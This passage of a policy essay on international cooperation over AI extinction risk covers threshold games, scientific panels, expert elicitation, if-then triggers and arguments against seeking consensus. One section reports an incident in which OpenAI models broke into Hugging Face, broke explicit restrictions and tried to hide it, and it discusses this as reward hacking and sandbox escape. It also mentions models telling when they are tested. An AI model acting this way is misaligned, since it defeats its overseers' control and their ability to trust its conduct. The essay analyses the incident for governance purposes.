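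Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% contributed at least $120, compared with 30% of those that never learned more about it. The share was only 40% among groups that received a warning narrowing the range to $84–156, and 70% among groups whose warning narrowed it to $108–132. With ten groups of each kind, the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance.

Uncertainty did less harm here than in the one-round games. The uninformed groups contributed $101 on average, far more than the $11 that Hurlstone and colleagues calculated for purely selfish players and close to the $107 that would have been best for the group, given what its members knew. Their failures to reach the $120 threshold therefore resulted as much from a sensible gamble as from selfishness. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than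 when they face none. A warning of catastrophe may therefore encourage some cooperation even if nobody can specify the threshold.

### Doubting the limit and doubting the danger

In these games, players were uncertain about the threshold even though no experts disagreed about it. Every player in a group received the same description of the danger and had no reason to doubt it. The games therefore show how shared uncertainty affects cooperation, and their results do not directly apply to a public dispute among experts.

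Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but this finding may not apply to disputes about extinction from AI. The loss in the experiment varied between €10 and €20, so it was always worth avoiding, whereas people who dispute AI extinction disagree about whether there will be an enormous loss or none. In the game with a known threshold, giving 15 chips cost a player about €5.25 after returns. A player who put the chance of the €15 loss below 35% would have done better to give nothing, even if the other nine gave their share. Dissent about whether the loss will happen at all could therefore break up cooperation that survived uncertainty about its size.

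The two kinds of doubt also reinforce each other. Let *p* be the probability that a player gives to the danger being real, *X* the loss, and *R* again the width of the range. An extra unit is worth giving if

0.05 + *p* × *X*/*R* > 1.

With a range of 100 and an illustrative loss of 1,000, a player who puts the danger at 20% values an extra unit at 2.05 and gives it. That probability was the final median of the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. A player who puts the danger at 0.12%, the skeptics' median, values the unit at about 0.06 and doesn't give it. The skeptic would give only if the loss were about 80,000 times the cost of a unit. Some people would consider extinction at least that bad, so even a skeptic might favor restraint, but a government that counts only its own near-term losses probably would not.

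This suggests that the threat of a large enough catastrophe can sustain cooperation even when the threshold is unknown, provided that the players believe the threat. They also have to trust one another to contribute, because one player's units achieve little while the total is far below the range. A government that believes the skeptics can therefore undermine the agreement even if other governments don't believe them, since the others may be unable to reach a safe total without its contribution.

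### From students to great powers

Surveys and student games differ from real decisions about AI. People give up nothing when they tell a researcher that they support action. The Paris experiment suggests that officials are harder to persuade than students, so consensus messages, which have small effects on the public, may have even smaller effects on governments. But officials also spend years on a subject and have scientists to advise them, conditions that no survey experiment reproduces.

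The threshold games leave out rivalry. Students who bought chips gave up a little money but did not give anyone else in the group power over them. Fear of a rival could prevent an agreement on AI even if everyone knew where the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg's players also faced no pressure from voters or corporate lobbyists.

The number of players matters too, and here the games may be too pessimistic. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that a large emitter such as China or the United States could find it in its own interest to cut emissions if it were confident that enough others would do so, because its own cuts would help to prevent the catastrophe. The worked example can show how much size helps. Suppose the ten players merge into two blocs of five. Each bloc now receives 0.25 from every unit and loses 75 in a catastrophe, so with a threshold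 between 100 and 200 an extra unit is worth

0.25 + 75/100 = 1.00,

exactly what it costs. Two large powers with no other quarrel would be on the edge of cooperating in conditions where ten small ones would fail. If the United States and China account for most of the most advanced AI, an unknown threshold may be less of an obstacle than the ten-player games imply, and their rivalry more of one.

Negotiators can also change the incentives without knowing where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg credit the ozone treaty's success partly to its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside it. If a country loses more from such restrictions than it gains by leaving the effort to others, it will want to join as long as it expects others to join. A country outside the treaty lost trade whether or not its scientists agreed about the danger, which helps to explain how governments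 kept the agreement together even though they had signed it without knowing how much chlorine was too much.

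## Could a scientific body produce a finding on AI that governments cannot set aside?

In the threshold games, every player accepted the same description of the danger. Governments share no such description of the danger from AI, and a scientific body might try to supply one. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, thought the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already done this for inequality. In the panel's July release (2026), he called the realities the panel had documented "impossible to set aside". But on September 22, a day after the panel published its brief on loss of control, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

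No finding can compel a government to act, but denying some findings has consequences for officials. The US Environmental Protection Agency dropped its scientific argument against climate rules, probably because judges would have asked for evidence. A finding on AI would have to put officials who want to deny it in a similar position.

### What would give a finding authority

Experts can agree because they are right or because they all trained in the same place. Hulme's chapter on the UN's climate panel, *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, uses the philosopher Boaz Miller's three conditions under which agreement is a sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, several lines of evidence converge, and the experts come from varied social backgrounds. To be useful to governments, a finding must also address a question narrow enough to answer, state its level of confidence, and have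 authors whom rival governments accept.

AI researchers have the most trouble agreeing on standards of evidence, because some trust long theoretical arguments and others first want to see a system do something dangerous. Asking a narrow question helps because it can be one that both sides know how to check.

Whether governments accept a report's authors depends partly on nationality. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has two American members, two Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the panel's July findings without objection in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), though it mostly repeated the press release. The United States had voted against the panel's membership, so a government can evidently reject a body that includes its own scientists.

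### Three candidate statements

The table sets out three statements that a panel might try to agree on, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Statement | Support in the evidence | Likely dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods cannot guarantee control of more capable systems | Strong | Few would deny it, but skeptics would call it trivial |
| Agents have pursued goals their developers did not intend | Strong for the behavior, disputed for the "goals" | People who blame the companies or their security |
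| Extinction this century is likely | Weak | Skeptics and most of the worried researchers |

The UN panel has already published something close to the statement about guarantees. An official can shrug it off, because engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will stand either. The statement would be harder to dismiss if it named a standard. Suppose an agent completes *n* independent test tasks without once breaking a safety rule. Statisticians can then be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about

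3/*n*.

A developer would need about three million tests without a violation to show that an agent breaks the rules less than once in a million tasks. Those tests would prove little if the agent could tell that it was being tested, and nobody can test a more capable system before it exists. A scientific body could set a limit like this and report whether any developer has shown that its agents meet it. Yann LeCun could accept that report and still expect people to solve the problem as they go.

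The break-in at Hugging Face is the obvious evidence that agents have pursued unintended goals, but it can be read another way. Common Dreams wrote that OpenAI's models were essentially just doing their assignment, and quoted the policy researcher Peter Wildeford's explanation that the model "wanted to do well on an exam". On this reading, OpenAI intended the goal of a high score and objected only to the means. In *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, Küsters calls the incident textbook reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want. He attributes the risk to the freedom OpenAI gave the model rather than to the model itself. An executive quoted in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026) blames companies' oversight of AI.

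None of these critics denies what the agents did. A panel could therefore write that agents, without a person directing each step, have broken explicit restrictions and tried to hide it. This wording leaves out the claim by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI about goals that agents adopt in training, but it would hold regardless of who is right about the causes.

Some legislators acted before that dispute ended. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) reports that two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident in support. The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. But introducing a bill takes little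 effort, and most bills fail.

Very few researchers could endorse a statement that extinction is "likely", which on the climate panel's scale means a probability of at least 66%. Only about one in twenty respondents to Katja Grace's survey gave a probability above 70%, even though her question covered more than extinction. Among the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median final forecast was 20%.

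A panel that considered the statement would therefore reject it, and the rejection could mislead people. On the climate panel's scale, anything up to 33% also counts as "unlikely", so a summary for ministers could describe a one-in-five chance of extinction as unlikely. A more useful question would be whether the risk is high enough to justify a particular precaution. Researchers would be split on that too, since Grace's respondents divided fairly evenly over whether the chance of such an outcome was at least 10%.

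### A consensus forged at a conference

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that nobody was working to get scientists to agree about the evidence on AI, which is a different job from reviewing it. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best available review and wants it to remain a review. He thinks the AI summits are too political, and contrasts Vance's dismissal of AI safety in Paris with Vice President Kamala Harris's 2023 reference to "threats to humanity as a whole". He wrote before the UN panel existed in its present form.

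Bommasani's candidate is NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where Field recruited most of his respondents. It drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and policymakers might respect its reputation. Bommasani proposes modest trials: a standing working group, a track for papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He would start with technical questions that hold up policy, such as which tests of AI systems are trustworthy. European law already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but researchers have not agreed on which evaluations qualify.

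Bommasani expects some colleagues to object that policy is not NeurIPS's business. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and has repeatedly widened its scope. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before they built a consensus, and that researchers who disagree can still agree on better measurements or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty.

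The second reply is stronger than the comparison with climate science, where researchers could measure a planet that was already warming. But Bommasani deliberately leaves out questions that depend on ideology, such as whether to regulate AI at all. His process could produce an agreed test for dangerous hacking ability sooner than a finding on extinction risk. It would also have trouble with rival governments. AI companies help fund NeurIPS and send many of its participants. Bommasani acknowledges this conflict of interest and thinks the conference can manage it.

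### Numbers with reasons attached

A body can also report disagreement precisely instead of trying to end it. One way to do this is structured expert elicitation, a set of methods for getting careful estimates from experts when there is too little data to calculate an answer. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes it as standard in high-stakes fields and cites American nuclear regulators among its users.

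*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one such method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a version of the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues also used. The experts discuss where their first estimates differ, but nobody has to change their mind. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous words and share evidence. In that study, cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest hacking task that an imaginary AI model could solve, and estimated how likely a criminal group with access to the model would be to develop and deploy malware. Repeating this with harder tasks turned test scores into estimates of risk.

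Collecting expert estimates is slow. Each set of estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A single ransomware scenario required 50 of these sets from each expert, and the process took weeks or months.

Extinction is harder to break into steps than ransomware, but the attempt could show where people disagree. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Someone who gives each an 80% chance arrives at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Their totals differ by a factor of ten, although their estimates for each step are much closer. A minister who saw only the totals would think that one of them must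 be unreasonable.

How a body combines the answers also matters. The median limits the influence of extreme answers, and in Grace's survey it was 5%. An official who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should instead use the mean, which was 16.2%. A precaution that costs a tenth as much as the loss it would prevent is worth taking only if the chance of that loss is above 10%, so it would be justified by the mean but not the median. A report should therefore include the full distribution of estimates, the majority's and minority's reasons, and the evidence that would change each group's mind.

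The climate panel's rules already allow formal minority reports on its summaries, but Hulme notes that authors rarely use them. He compares scientific assessment with courts, where a majority ruling carries authority even when some judges dissent. But governments don't have to obey a scientific panel the way a losing litigant has to obey a court.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

Governments could also decide now what they will do if an AI system shows a particular ability. Bommasani mentions such if-then protocols as a way for opponents to reach agreement. Let *T* be the test result that triggers a measure, *c* the cost of the measure, and *L* the loss it would prevent if the danger is real. The expected benefit of signing up is

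P(*T*) × [P(danger | *T*) × *L* − *c*].

This is positive whenever P(danger | *T*) is greater than *c*/*L*, however small P(*T*) is. A skeptic who thinks the result will almost certainly never come can sign alongside someone who expects it next year. The skeptic gives up very little by signing, because they expect that the measure will never take effect.

The two sides still have to agree roughly on what the result would mean. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, a skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 1% to 3.37% if the crux event happened. Even then, the skeptic would accept a measure costing 2% of the potential loss but refuse one costing 10%. Triggers therefore remove the argument about whether AI will become dangerous in a given way, but leave part of the argument about how much to sacrifice if it does.

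They also need a good measure, and Bommasani finds researchers divided over the most common one, the number of operations used to train a model. Biden's executive order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials can count operations fairly reliably, but critics say the count is a poor guide to risk. Data on how people use a model may be a better guide to its risks but are harder to collect.

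*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists clear and workable "red lines" for loss of control as research still to be done, along with tests that work even when a model can tell it is being tested, so the tests a treaty would need are not ready. But the more than 100 contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, so researchers from rival countries can at least agree on what to look for. The contributors describe such cooperation as putting the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage, which probably helped.

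Whether governments accept a finding also depends on who runs the tests. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a reassuring result from such a center, and American officials would feel the same about one from a Chinese center. Each side would need to watch the other's tests or repeat them.

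### The case against seeking consensus

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the climate panel's search for agreement drew attention away from extreme outcomes and toward expected ones. Its main example is sea level. In 2007 the panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100. That range left out rapid changes in the flow of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, which the models could not represent. The West Antarctic sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five meters. The range was also narrower than in the previous report, with a lower upper end, although recent observations had shown that scientists understood the ice less well than they had thought.

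Oppenheimer and colleagues add that ozone assessments had made a similar mistake. Before 1985, most researchers discounted the chemical reactions later found to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, and nearly all models omitted them. Oppenheimer's group recommends expert elicitation and short, focused reports, perhaps from competing teams.

A letter summarized in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) defended the panel, calling several of the criticisms misleading, and Oppenheimer's team acknowledged that the full chapters did describe the uncertainties. But few ministers read the chapters. The criticism applies more strongly to AI, as Bommasani concedes, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A group that reports only what everyone accepts will leave out the extreme risks that the warning is about.

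In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) doubts that better science settles political disputes. He starts with the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where the disputed answer was a whole number that could be found by counting. The official margin was 537 votes, but machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots. An unofficial recount later found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid. Courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true total, whereas Sarewitz thinks a team of experts would have gone on arguing.

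He calls the problem an "excess of objectivity". Nature is so complicated that each side can find sound facts to support what it already values, and more research gives both sides more facts to choose from. Experts also look harder for flaws when more is at stake, so uncertainty can grow with political importance. He thinks politicians should argue openly about values first and then ask scientists to help with the goals they choose. Six years later, *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) observed that the American dispute over warming had become more bitter after 20 years and $25 billion of government research.

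Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, reply that Sarewitz separates facts from values again after showing how entangled they are. A more practical objection is that politicians can't debate how much to pay for safety from a danger until somebody has told them roughly how large it is. Sarewitz treats ozone as a possible exception, though he gives much of the credit to diplomacy and the invention of substitutes.

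His argument seems weaker for AI researchers than for governments. The researchers mostly disagree about forecasts, not values, so evidence could bring them closer. Governments disagree about how much growth or military advantage they would give up, which experiments will not settle.

A forced consensus could also silence skeptics who turn out to be right. Hulme cites an experiment in which similarly qualified groups of experts drew quite different conclusions from identical data, so experts can dissent without being careless or corrupt. If a panel declared a catastrophe likely within ten years and none came, people might ignore its next warning. The Safety Report's judgement about current systems, which was quickly outdated, suggests that a reassuring consensus carries the same risk.

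Publishing the dissent protects a panel against both errors, but Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment suggests that it may reduce public support. A panel that hid its skeptics might win more support at first, then lose it if one of them spoke to a newspaper.

### When agreement encourages a race

Governments may draw the wrong lesson from an authoritative finding. If scientists agree that AI will be powerful enough to threaten humanity, a president may conclude that his country must have it first. Trump rejected international regulation in the same speech in which he announced that his government would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", accepting the claim about power without the warning. Salvaggio (2026) complains in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that warnings of extinction work as free advertising for AI companies, because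 they keep drawing attention to their product's power.

The effect depends on what exactly the scientists agree about. Let *V* be the value to a government of building the most powerful AI first, *L* its loss if the system escapes control, and *k* the chance of keeping control. If it considers only these, it will race as long as

*k* × *V* > (1 − *k*) × *L*.

If *V* is 10, *L* is 50 and *k* is 90%, the left side is 9 and the right side is 5, so the government races. If a panel persuades the government that *k* is only 80%, the sides become 8 and 10, and it stops. But if the panel also persuades it that AI is twice as valuable as it thought, the left side rises to 16 and it races again. A finding that AI is both more powerful and harder to control than people believed could therefore leave policy unchanged or make it worse.

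A panel could probably tell the American government little that is new about *V*, since Trump had already called AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Its new findings would mostly be about control. Emphasizing control also makes sense because generals have no use for weapons they cannot control.

However, a government that expects its rival to keep building will think it faces much of the loss *L* whether or not it stops, so convincing one side is not enough. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, points out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. If Americans doubted that Xi meant what he said, a finding co-written by Chinese scientists would give them some reason to believe he too feared losing control of AI, though they would still want to inspect China's data centers.
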